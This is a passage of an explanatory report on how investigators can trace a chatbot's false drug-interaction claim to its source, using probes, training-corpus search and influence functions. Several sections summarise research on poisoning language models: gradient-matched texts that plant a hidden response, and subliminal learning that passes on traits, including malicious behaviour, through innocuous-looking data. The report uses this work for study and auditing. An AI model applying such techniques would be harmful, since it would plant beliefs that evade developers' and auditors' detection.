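A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, can test whether the model also represents the true answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained one to judge whether an answer was correct, then tested it on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each of three open models. On average, the probe was 40% better, in relative terms, at ranking true answers above false ones than the best score based on the models' output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer first even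 though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

If a probe shows that the model represents "no known interaction" as the true answer, ignorance is a poor explanation for the liver claim. The training data may have contained both versions, or a common association may have overridden what the model learned, as in Hu and colleagues' tests. The probe can't distinguish between these two explanations.

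Probe results are also easy to over-interpret. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes recovered the right sum when the model gave a wrong one, but they may have computed the sum themselves from the numbers in the question. Probes can also score well by picking up wording in the test questions and answers. *PARALLAX* (2026) therefore compares each probe with a baseline that sees only the text of the answer, and treats a lead of less than 0.05 AUROC as a warning that this may be happening.

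A model's output probabilities sometimes contain knowledge that its answers don't show. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examines models that judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises. One model always answered "yes", but the gap between its probabilities for "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with a score of 0.887. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised its accuracy to 81%. An investigator should therefore compare output probabilities before training a probe.

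### When a stable answer is still a guess

A claim the model repeats every time may not have come from its data. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) give evidence for this in *The Alignment Paradox*. They put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their chat versions. Each base model gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. Each chat version gave between 560 and 2,061 such answers, an increase of 10 to 35 times.

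The researchers then sampled ten new answers to each question a chat model had answered confidently but wrongly. In 68.4% of cases, it repeated the same false name every time. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for chat models, barely better than chance. Only 5% to 16% of the chat models' wrong answers were confident, but an investigator is more likely to be called in over one of these.

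When the developer has released the base model, comparing it with the chat model can help show where the false answer came from. If the base model spreads its probability over liver failure, rashes and kidney damage while the chat model always answers liver failure, later training probably made the answer stable. If the base model already strongly favours liver failure, but shows no such preference on the control pairs, pretraining data is the more likely source. Even in the first case, the base model may have learned the claim weakly from a text in its pretraining data, and later training may have amplified it.

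In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all matched the model's most probable one. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors held steady or increased slightly. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 at detecting inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 at detecting self-consistent ones. Even probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored lower on self-consistent errors (0.75 to 0.86) than on inconsistent ones (0.86 to 0.96). Tan and colleagues don't settle on a cause for self-consistent errors, but they name misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training as possible causes.

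They also found that different models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. An unusual falsehood that appears in models from several developers is therefore evidence that the models trained on a shared text. It could also be a common default guess, which the control pairs would reveal, or one developer may have trained a model on another's output.

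Models can even learn falsehoods they made up themselves. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studied reinforcement learning, a training stage in which the model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer and receives a reward based only on whether the answer is right. When it is, training also reinforces any false remarks in the reasoning. For example, the model might correctly name velorin's manufacturer after falsely stating in its reasoning that the drug causes liver failure when taken with tasocept.

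Researchers trained six open models on 3,609 questions and extracted false statements from the reasoning behind correct answers. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and gave it to versions of the model saved during training. After training had rewarded a false statement, the models chose it 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false statements from questions that the models never trained on, the increase was 0.17 points. The models learned statements they had immediately retracted in their reasoning just as well as the others. They also chose "none of the above", when it was available, 7.23 points less often than before. A further round of training did not erase the effect.

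The increases are modest, and choosing a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. But Atmakuru and Goyal also found that the probability of generating the false statements rose sharply after the rewarded update. The model may therefore have learned the liver claim from text that no person wrote. In that case, the claim would have begun as a confabulation but would behave like a learned fact, and an investigator who searched the pretraining data would find nothing. The investigator could trace the claim only through the model's reasoning from reinforcement learning, if the developer saved it.

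A stable answer is evidence that the model learned the liver claim from training text, but it would prove this on its own only if confabulations were almost never stable. Suppose there is a 20% chance before testing that the claim came from training text, and that 90% of falsehoods learned from text are stable, compared with 30% of confabulations. A stable answer would then raise the chance to 43%. These rates are guesses, and the rate for confabulations probably varies a lot between models.

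### When a learned claim looks like a guess

Varied answers don't rule out the training data as the source of a falsehood. Miao and Kearns explain that a model gives low confidence to a fact it has seen only once, so the fact becomes hard to distinguish from plausible falsehoods. The same would be true of a planted claim that appeared only once. Even repeated false claims can have a small effect if true ones outnumber them, as in the *Layer of Truth* experiments.

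Suppose forty hoax pages raised the share of answers predicting liver failure from 10% to 40%. Ten answers might then split four, three, two and one, with an entropy of 1.28 nats, and look like ordinary guessing. Without the pages, only one of the ten would have mentioned liver failure. The control pairs could reveal this increase, but ten answers are too few to measure it well, so the investigator would need a hundred or more for velorin and for the controls. Questioning may miss a planted claim if the model makes it only when the prompt contains a trigger.

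If the model's answers vary and resemble its answers to the controls, it is less likely to have learned the falsehood. If it makes the claim only about velorin and repeats it when the question is reworded, and the base model makes the same claim, there is strong reason to search the corpus for it. Weaker evidence can also justify a search if the training data is available.

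## Search the training data for the false claim

If the chatbot seems to have learned the claim about velorin and tasocept, the next step is to search the training data for possible sources. Reading several trillion tokens for every query would take far too long, so search tools use an index built in advance.

### How the search works

One kind of index is a table that counts n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens. These tables grow almost exponentially with n. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) puts the five-token table for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens at 28 terabytes. Looking up the whole phrase "velorin with tasocept causes liver failure" would need an even larger table, because the phrase is longer than five tokens.

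The search tool Infini-gram uses a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text, and a suffix array lists all the positions in the alphabetical order of their suffixes. For the text "aabaca", the suffixes in order are a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca, so the array is 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. This order puts all the occurrences of a search term next to each other in the list. To count "a", the software finds the first and last suffixes that begin with it and gets four. It finds each end by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens, however long the phrase is. Infini-gram's indexes cover four open collections with 5 trillion tokens in all. On the 1.4-trillion-token collection, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

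The drawback is that the index is 3.5 times as large as the tokenised text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced it to 44% of the size of the original text. They used a compressed structure, common in genetics, that stores one in every 32 entries of the suffix array and recalculates the others when needed. They indexed 46 terabytes of text, including three Common Crawl releases from early 2025, in the equivalent of 50 days on one machine. Searches are slower. Counting takes up to 0.4 seconds for a short phrase and up to 25 seconds for one of 1,000 characters.

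Both tools find only exact strings. Keyword ranking is more forgiving. The usual formula, BM25, gives document D the score

Σ IDF(w) × f(w)(k + 1) / [f(w) + k(1 − b + b·|D|/L)],

summed over the words w in the query. Here f(w) is the number of times w appears in the document, |D| is the document's length, L is the average length, and k and b are constants. IDF(w) is high for rare words, so "velorin" counts for much more than "liver". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long documents lose points. BM25 ignores word order, however, so a page denying that velorin causes liver failure scores about as well as one asserting it.

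In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) present a search tool that keeps the word order of the query but also accepts similar, extra and missing words. On 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of their searches took less than 0.3 seconds. They used the tool to look for test questions that had leaked into a training corpus. Exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and soft search flagged another 36, of which 29 were real leaks. Near matches need careful reading because a search for "olympics gold medalist" also returns "olympics silver medalist". A search for velorin and liver failure could return a page about kidney failure.

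### What OLMoTrace returns

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool on infini-gram for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. It works in five steps:

1. Find the longest runs of words in the answer that appear verbatim in the training data.
2. Keep the most distinctive runs, judged by how rare their tokens are. An answer of 458 tokens keeps 23.
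3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each run.
4. Merge overlapping runs and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by BM25, using the user's prompt and the answer as the query.

The search covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, from pretraining to the last stage of fine-tuning. The first three steps, which do most of the computation, take 4.46 seconds on average. Many of the documents the search returns are only loosely relevant. GPT-4o rated their relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average was 1.82 for the top document and 1.50 for the top five.

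For the pharmacist's answer, OLMoTrace might highlight "causes liver failure" and return pages about other drugs. A more useful search would require both drug names. Infini-gram can find documents that contain several phrases, so the investigator could search for those containing "velorin", "tasocept" and either "liver" or "hepatic".

### The HALoGEN results

In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) made the largest attempt to trace false statements this way. They gave 14 models 10,923 prompts across nine tasks and checked about 150,000 answers automatically. Error rates varied greatly by task. GPT-4 invented 4% of the software packages it used, but 86% of its output was wrong on yes-or-no questions that also asked for a justification.

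For some of these errors, they searched training corpora and sorted the results into three types:

- Type A: the correct fact was in the data.
- Type B: a false claim was in the data, or a true one that the model took out of context.
- Type C: neither was in the data.

An error can be both type A and type B. For example, a corpus may contain both news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites' claims that he was born in Kenya. In this report, type C errors count as confabulations, as do type A errors when no text contains the false claim. Type B errors may come from poisoned data or honest errors in the data, but some are confabulations in which the model misused a harmless text.

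| Task | Errors traced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 25 to 73 invented package names from each of eight models | 38% to 72% of the names appear in the corpus searched |
| Describing a meeting between two people who never lived at the same time | 100 invented meetings from each of three models | The two names seldom appear in the same document |
| Naming the university a US senator attended | 500 errors by six models | For the Llama models, the correct university is often in the corpus |
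| Summarising a news article | 100 false statements | 83% misread the article, and 17% added an outside fact |
| Simplifying a text | 49 statements with a checkable invented term | 65% of the terms appear in the data |

For the package result, the researchers read the documents that matched five names from each model. The documents were mostly correct, and the models had taken the names out of context. The matches included private modules within someone's project, outdated packages, functions belonging to other packages, and names from other programming languages. The package result is therefore not evidence that the models learned false claims from the data. Some names, such as "my_class" and "container", would probably turn up in any large collection of code. A useful control would be to search for plausible names that no model had produced. If half of those also appeared, a match rate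 of 50% would mean little.

The result for meetings is stronger because the test counted an error as type B whenever both names appeared in the same document. Few errors met even this lenient standard, so the models probably invented most of these meetings.

Only OLMo's training data was public, so Ravichander and colleagues searched substitutes for the other models. They used C4, a cleaned portion of Common Crawl, for the Llama models and OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training set, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Searching a substitute doesn't establish whether a name was in the real training data. The models are also hard to compare because the corpora differ and the counts are small (the 72% is 21 names out of 29). The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models.

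### Vegetative electron microscopy

People noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" before anyone traced it to a model. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym flagged it on the forum PubPeer in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates fraudulent papers, then speculated that it came from a 1959 article in which "vegetative" appeared in the left column, directly across from "electron microscopy" in the right column.

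Snoswell and colleagues later identified the two papers, both from the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*, and published excerpts from the scans that show the merged columns. This step is therefore well documented.

The explanation that the phrase came from a Farsi translation error is an inference. The Iranian papers date from 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed, so that model can't have supplied the phrase. A slip of one dot is plausible because scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. When the publisher MDPI corrected another paper, it changed "vegetative" to "scanning", which fits this explanation. Elsevier at first defended the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Retraction Watch contacted authors about two of the papers but got no reply.

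In the completion tests, GPT-3 produced the phrase and GPT-2 and BERT did not, which shows directly that some models had learned it. For one snippet of the original papers, the 17 most probable completions from a GPT-3.5 model all contained the phrase. The researchers also found the error in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. A model is very unlikely to guess such a specific phrase, but the tests can't show whether it learned the phrase from the scans or from the later papers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 could even have learned it from discussions of the mistake.

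The claim that the phrase entered through Common Crawl is also an inference, based on GPT-3 having trained on Common Crawl when GPT-2 and BERT had not. But GPT-3 also trained on collections of books that GPT-2 lacked, and it was over 100 times larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorise more.

Searching the crawls made before GPT-3 was trained would be a more direct test. Snoswell and colleagues note that most researchers outside large technology companies lack the computing power to work with Common Crawl. Xu and colleagues estimate that indexing all of it, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days, which a well-funded laboratory could afford. Finding the phrase would still not prove that the page containing it passed OpenAI's filtering.

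It is also uncertain how much language models helped spread the phrase. By April 2025 it had appeared in 22 papers, and its use had grown in the 2020s. Authors may have copied it from chatbots, but paper mills (businesses that produce fake research papers) may also have copied it from one another.

### Why a match does not prove the cause

Suppose a search finds forty pages warning that velorin and tasocept cause liver failure. Those pages may not have caused the model's answer. The OLMoTrace paper warns against treating the tool's matches as causes.

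The model might have given the same answer without the pages, because "liver failure" is its default guess about drug interactions. The questions about invented drug pairs help to test this, and so can the corpus. If another forty pages in it state that the combination causes kidney damage, and the model never mentions kidney damage, the number of pages alone can't explain the claim about the liver.

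Web pages that contain the false claim may be newer than the model, and someone may even have copied the claim from the chatbot. The investigator should therefore search the corpus the developer used, rather than a recent copy of the web, and compare the date of each crawl with the date training ended. They should also read each page in full, because some may quote the claim to deny it.

Forty pages that pass these checks are good evidence that the model could have learned the claim from its data. To estimate how much they contributed, an investigator needs influence scores or a model trained without those pages.

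### Why finding nothing does not prove confabulation

An empty search is stronger evidence that the claim was absent from the training data if the search was likely to find it when present. Suppose the investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the training text stated the claim, and a search would find 80% of such claims. An empty result lowers the chance to 17%. If the index covers only half of the training data, and the search would therefore find only 40% of such claims, an empty result lowers the chance only to 38%.

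Paraphrase is the most common reason a search misses a claim. *SoftMatcha 2* compares single words, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States" and might also miss "hepatotoxicity" in a search for "liver failure". Exact search has more trouble with rewording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace, an exact-search tool, on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match into shorter pieces that many documents share, and for passages longer than 15 tokens the true source no longer ranked first.

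An exact search misses translations of the claim. If the warning about velorin was in Farsi, the investigator would have to translate the query, and drug names may have several spellings in another alphabet.

A model can also assemble a claim from separate pages, such as one about velorin's drug family and another about how that family interacts with tasocept. If the second page is wrong, the false claim comes from an error in the data, even though no page mentions both drugs. Ravichander and colleagues searched for facts as the models stated them, and they acknowledge that a corpus can imply a fact without stating it.

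The false claim may also come from text that the developer never put in the corpus, such as the reasoning the model wrote during reinforcement learning. Atmakuru and Goyal found a false fact in about 25% to 55% of the sentences in that reasoning.

### Training that teaches what the text never states

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, made models learn a response that appeared nowhere in their training data. They wanted to help the owner of a dataset detect whether someone had trained on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and adds poisoned texts that never contain the secret sequence. The method relies on gradients, which describe how a training step on a text would change the weights. Software adjusts each poisoned text to maximise

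cos(∇ log p(secret response | secret prompt), ∇ log p(poisoned text)).

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction. Training on the poisoned text then changes the weights in much the same way as training on the secret.

The researchers trained models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned. They then entered the secret prompt and counted how often the secret tokens were among a model's most probable predictions. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a given token would be in the top 20 by chance about 0.04% of the time. The largest model predicted enough of the tokens in four five-token responses that the probability of this happening by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

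A search for the secret response would find nothing, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the model had made it up. This risk is remote for now in a case like velorin's, because the secrets were random tokens after a long random prompt, and the experiments did not test a readable claim. The poisoned texts were also gibberish, and a standard quality filter rejected them all. Searching the corpus for strange text would be a better check than looking for the claim.

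Subliminal learning can pass on a trait through text that looks normal. Typically, researchers tell a "teacher" model to love an animal and have it write lists of numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number, then fine-tune a "student" copy of the same base model on the lists. The student may then name that animal as its favourite.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested this with ordinary prose, using GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. The teacher paraphrased 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, and filters removed paraphrases that changed the meaning or contained words linked to the chosen animal. After fine-tuning on 10,000 paraphrases from a dolphin-loving teacher, the student chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a student of a neutral teacher. When the original sentences contained insults about dolphins, the increase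 was still 18.1 points. Results varied by animal, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

The effect extends beyond animal preferences. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, found that a student trained on number lists from a misaligned teacher gave malicious responses 29.55% of the time. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences transferred in eight other fine-tuning tasks.

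Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. The effect vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. Before training, it mentioned them in 8.9%.

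In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a learning rate tuned for each set-up. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest LoRA add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning also passed on the preference when they used far more data. The effect can therefore occur with or without LoRA, but the risk is lower for a developer who fine-tunes all the weights on a small dataset.

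There is little evidence that subliminal learning can teach a specific factual claim. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the usual method failed to transfer a statement that relates several things, "AI is superior to humans", and that even simple preferences transferred clearly in only one of four models. "Velorin with tasocept causes liver failure" is at least as complex. The paper also proposes a stronger method, so this limit may not last.

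If a false claim did spread this way, reading the training data would not reveal it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that even someone who traced the behaviour to the right data would not see the connection. The investigator would therefore need to know which model wrote the data. Transfer is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, so if the pharmacist's chatbot was fine-tuned on text from a closely related model, the investigator should ask that model about velorin too.

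## Rank training examples by their influence on the statement

Training data attribution scores each training example on its contribution to a given output. It can help show whether the forty pages about velorin and tasocept influenced the chatbot's answer, and can find pages that contributed without stating the claim. The best-studied method is the influence function, which estimates how an output would change if one example were given slightly more or less weight in training. This method requires access to the model's parameters and training data.

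### From leaving out a page to a formula

Removing one page, z, from the training data and retraining the model would show whether z supported the false statement, q (the query). We would compare the old and new models' loss on q, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each model gives q. If the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.7 without z, the statement has become about half as probable, so the page supported it.

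Testing every page this way would take as many training runs as there are pages. The influence function replaces those runs with a calculation:

1. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss L over n examples. At the minimum, the average gradient ∇L, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, is zero.
2. Give page z a little extra weight ε in that average. The new minimum satisfies (1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ) + ε∇L(z) = 0. Setting ε to −1/n removes the page altogether.
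3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε to find how the weights move: dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z). Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
4. Multiply by the gradient of the query's loss to find how the loss on the false statement moves, then set ε to −1/n. Removing the page changes that loss by about (1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

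The factor 1/n is the same for every page and doesn't affect the ranking, so the score is usually written without it:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

With this sign convention, a positive score means that removing the page would make the statement less probable, and a negative score means that the page worked against the statement. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention. Koh and Liang (2017), who adapted influence functions from robust statistics to deep learning, reported the effect of giving an example more weight, so their scores have the opposite sign. An investigator who confuses the two conventions would blame the pages that contradict the statement.

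### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights. The first affects the loss on thousands of texts about drugs, so the curvature is high, at 4. The second affects the loss on only a few texts and has a curvature of 0.5. The Hessian is then diag(4, 0.5), and its inverse is diag(0.25, 2).

The false statement about velorin has the gradient (1, 1). A general guide to liver damage has the gradient (2, 0), and a hoax page about velorin has (0, 1). The dot product with the statement's gradient is 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2 for the guide and 1 for the hoax page, so the guide ranks first. Weighting the components by the inverse Hessian's diagonal entries, 0.25 and 2, changes the scores to 1 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 for the guide and 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 for the hoax page, so the hoax page ranks first.

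The ranking flips because thousands of other texts constrain the first weight, but few constrain the second. Removing the guide would therefore barely change the first weight, while removing the hoax page would change the second much more. The absolute effect is still small. If the model had trained on 1,000 examples, removing the hoax page would raise the loss on the statement by about 2/1,000, which lowers the statement's probability by 0.2%.

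### How to make the calculation affordable

A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries, far too many to store or invert. The gradients are also large. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) puts the gradient for a single training example at 16 gigabytes for a model of that size. Every practical method therefore simplifies the Hessian, compresses the gradients, or does both.

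Gradient similarity compares the two gradients directly, without the Hessian. The original version, TracIn, adds up the comparisons over several checkpoints, while versions that need less compute use only the final weights. Gradient similarity is the fastest of these methods to set up, but it would rank the wrong page first in the example above.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes TrackStar, a method developed at Google that keeps a rough version of the Hessian. TrackStar divides each part of the gradient by its typical size, then compresses the result to 65,536 numbers using a random projection, which roughly preserves the similarity between gradients. It estimates the Hessian from how the compressed gradients vary together, and gives less weight to whatever the queries have in common, such as the wording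 "What happens if a patient takes…". Finally, it scales every gradient to the same length. Without this step, long, irrelevant pages often rank near the top because they have large gradients.

K-FAC stays closer to the true Hessian. It treats each layer separately and assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix of a trillion entries with two matrices of a million each. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvature in each direction, which takes another pass through the data. Sindlinger and colleagues found that the two methods gave nearly identical rankings, so they used K-FAC for their main tests.

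Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in *LoRIF* using GPT-2 small, which takes little enough compute to retrain many times on different parts of its data. They measured how well each method predicted the retrained models' outputs, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Method | Correlation with retraining | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
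| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, largest version | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| TrackStar, largest version | 0.26 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
| Gradient similarity (unscaled) | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |

EK-FAC is slow because it recomputes the training gradients for each batch of queries, while the other three methods store compressed gradients and reuse them. The slower method may be the better choice for an investigator with one disputed statement. But even its ranking has a correlation of only 0.39 with the results of retraining, so it will put many pages in the wrong order.

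LoRIF saves space by storing each gradient as the product of two thin matrices. For example, a 32-by-32 block of 1,024 numbers becomes two lists of 32, or 64 numbers in total. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses this setting for its index. Heo and colleagues go further and store only the sign of each compressed number, plus a scale for each part of the model. On GPT-2, their method predicted the results of retraining better than the other compression methods they tested, with one-sixteenth of the storage.

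Another approach is to train a small model to imitate the rankings. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) trained an encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar gradients get similar lists. The encoder scored examples 35 times faster than a standard gradient method on a 4-billion-parameter model. But it imitates a version of influence that leaves out the Hessian, and its accuracy drops significantly on kinds of text it didn't train on, which could easily include a hoax about a new drug.

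### The largest models and corpora so far

Roger Grosse and colleagues first applied EK-FAC to large language models in 2023, but scored only a sample of the pretraining corpus for a few queries. Chang and colleagues scored the whole corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model, which contained 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Their index of compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes.

Later work has reached larger models, but on much smaller datasets. Li and colleagues scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for the 70-billion-parameter model Apertus. Their most accurate index took up 1.3 tebibytes and answered 1,000 queries in 14 minutes. They leave testing such methods at true pretraining scale to future work. Heo and colleagues worked with fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, using less than 16 kilobytes per example. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence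 Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) covers models of up to 12 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, but it measures how much an example contributed to training in general, so it can't explain a particular statement.

Current models are trained on much larger corpora. For the 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches, an index like TrackStar's would need at least 760 terabytes. An index that stored 16 kilobytes per document would need about 51 terabytes, which is manageable, but computing a gradient for every document would still take roughly as much computation as training on the whole corpus once. A developer could do this for an important model, but few outside investigators could, even with open software such as *Bergson* (2026), which implements most of these methods.

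Scoring only a shortlist of training examples takes less compute. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) studied why models claim to be confident in their answers. For each answer, they used keyword search to find ten training examples about the question's subject and ten about expressing confidence, then computed gradients only for those. An investigator could do the same with the forty pages about velorin and a few hundred about other drug combinations. But keyword search misses influential pages that share few words with the statement, and finding those pages is one of the main reasons to use influence functions.

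### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss. Developers normally stop training large models well before that, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions, so H⁻¹ may not exist. Researchers usually replace the Hessian with an approximation that has no negative curvature, and add a constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction.

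Damping can change the ranking. In the two-weight example, a damping of 1 lowers the scores to 0.4 for the guide and 0.67 for the hoax page, so the hoax page stays first. With any damping above 3, the guide comes first again. The investigator should therefore repeat the calculation with several damping values and distrust a ranking that appears with only one of them.

These repairs also change what the score means. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), influence functions in practice approximate the "proximal Bregman response" rather than the effect of retraining without an example. This response is roughly how the finished model's parameters would shift if someone gave one page less weight while keeping the model's other predictions close to what they were. An investigator, however, wants to know what would have happened if the page had never been in the data.

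The effect of removing one page is hard to measure, because two training runs on the same data produce different models if the random seed differs. One page in a large corpus may well affect the model less than the seed does. On a small task with 1,024 training examples, Li and colleagues removed 50 examples one at a time and repeated the training with 50 seeds to average out the randomness. LoRIF's scores had an average correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects. Nobody can measure a single page's effect this way for a model that a developer has trained only once, on billions of documents.

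Each of the forty similar pages may have little effect even if together they caused the false answer, just as when an investigator removes retrieved passages one at a time. The investigator can add up the forty scores, but the sum does not account for how the pages reinforce or replace one another. A page that the model has learned thoroughly also has a small gradient, since little is left to learn from it. Chang and colleagues suspect that this is why fewer of the top results for very common facts were passages that stated the fact. Scaling gradients to the same length offsets some of this effect, but a page with a low score may still have contributed to the false answer.

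Group scores can still be useful. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* tested them by training 270 small models, each with a different group of sentences removed. According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary, removing the highest-scoring sentences that had no obvious connection to a grammatical rule reduced accuracy on that rule more than removing the same number of random sentences. The high-scoring sentences therefore mattered more as a group, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't show the scores predict how large the effect of removal will be.

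### The controlled test of November 2026

Most studies of influence functions in pretraining start with a finished model and check whether the top-ranked texts look plausible. Sindlinger and colleagues ran a stricter test. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that could have taught a particular fact or grammatical rule. When only the first model learned the fact or rule, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

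The experiments used GPT-2-type models of 125 million and 356 million parameters, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Most of the text came from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. For facts, the training data also included 4.8 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The experiments compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, with BM25 keyword ranking as a baseline.

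The grammar tests covered four rules, such as the one that allows "The boy hurt himself" but not "The boy hurt herself". On the largest corpus, removed sentences made up 86% of the ten most influential for one rule, about half for two others and 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". BM25 scored 100% on the pronouns, where matching the word was enough. Many of the other sentences ranked as most influential were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn the rule about "himself".

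The researchers used facts that linked two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, that appeared together in at least ten sentences. They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer above every alternative in three different wordings. They then removed all sentences containing both names, as well as those containing only one, unless that name was very common.

The removal made the second model fail on 52 of the 113 facts (46%) learned from Common Corpus and 261 of the 659 (40%) learned from Wikipedia. Overall accuracy fell by only three to four percentage points, partly because the filtered models got some other facts right that the full models had missed. More than half of the learned facts survived, even though the filter had removed every sentence it linked to both names. The filter may have missed unusual spellings, and the model may have guessed some answers from general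 patterns. A false claim about velorin could survive the removal of the hoax pages for the same reasons.

The influence tests used only the facts that the filtered models had lost, so the removed sentences mattered. Even so, for Common Corpus, at most 35% of the ten most influential sentences contained both names, and for Wikipedia, at most 26% did. These figures may overstate how often the sentences stated the fact, because a sentence such as "She flew from Warsaw to tour the rest of Poland" would count as a hit without saying that Warsaw is the capital.

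With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences ranked in the top ten mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These probably ranked high because scaling gradients to the same length gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text. Some other sentences had the right relation but the wrong entity, such as one about the capital of Germany for a question about France.

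These rankings are still much better than chance. Sindlinger and colleagues searched five million sentences plus those that mentioned the two entities, so ten random sentences would almost never have included a hit. But the full corpora contain 146 million and 196 million sentences, and searching all of them could return more irrelevant ones. TrackStar did best on facts, K-FAC did best on grammar, and gradient similarity was generally the weakest. The models were small and the researchers used one random seed for each corpus size, so the percentages may not hold for current chatbots.

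In the experiment, Sindlinger and colleagues scored each sentence on both the right answer and a wrong one, and subtracted the second score from the first. For velorin, an investigator could likewise subtract each page's influence on "velorin with tasocept causes kidney damage" from its influence on the claim about liver failure. This would remove much of the influence of pages that only make drug warnings more probable. The subtraction made little difference to the ranking in the tests on facts, but it helped considerably with two of the four grammatical rules.

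### Influence and factual support

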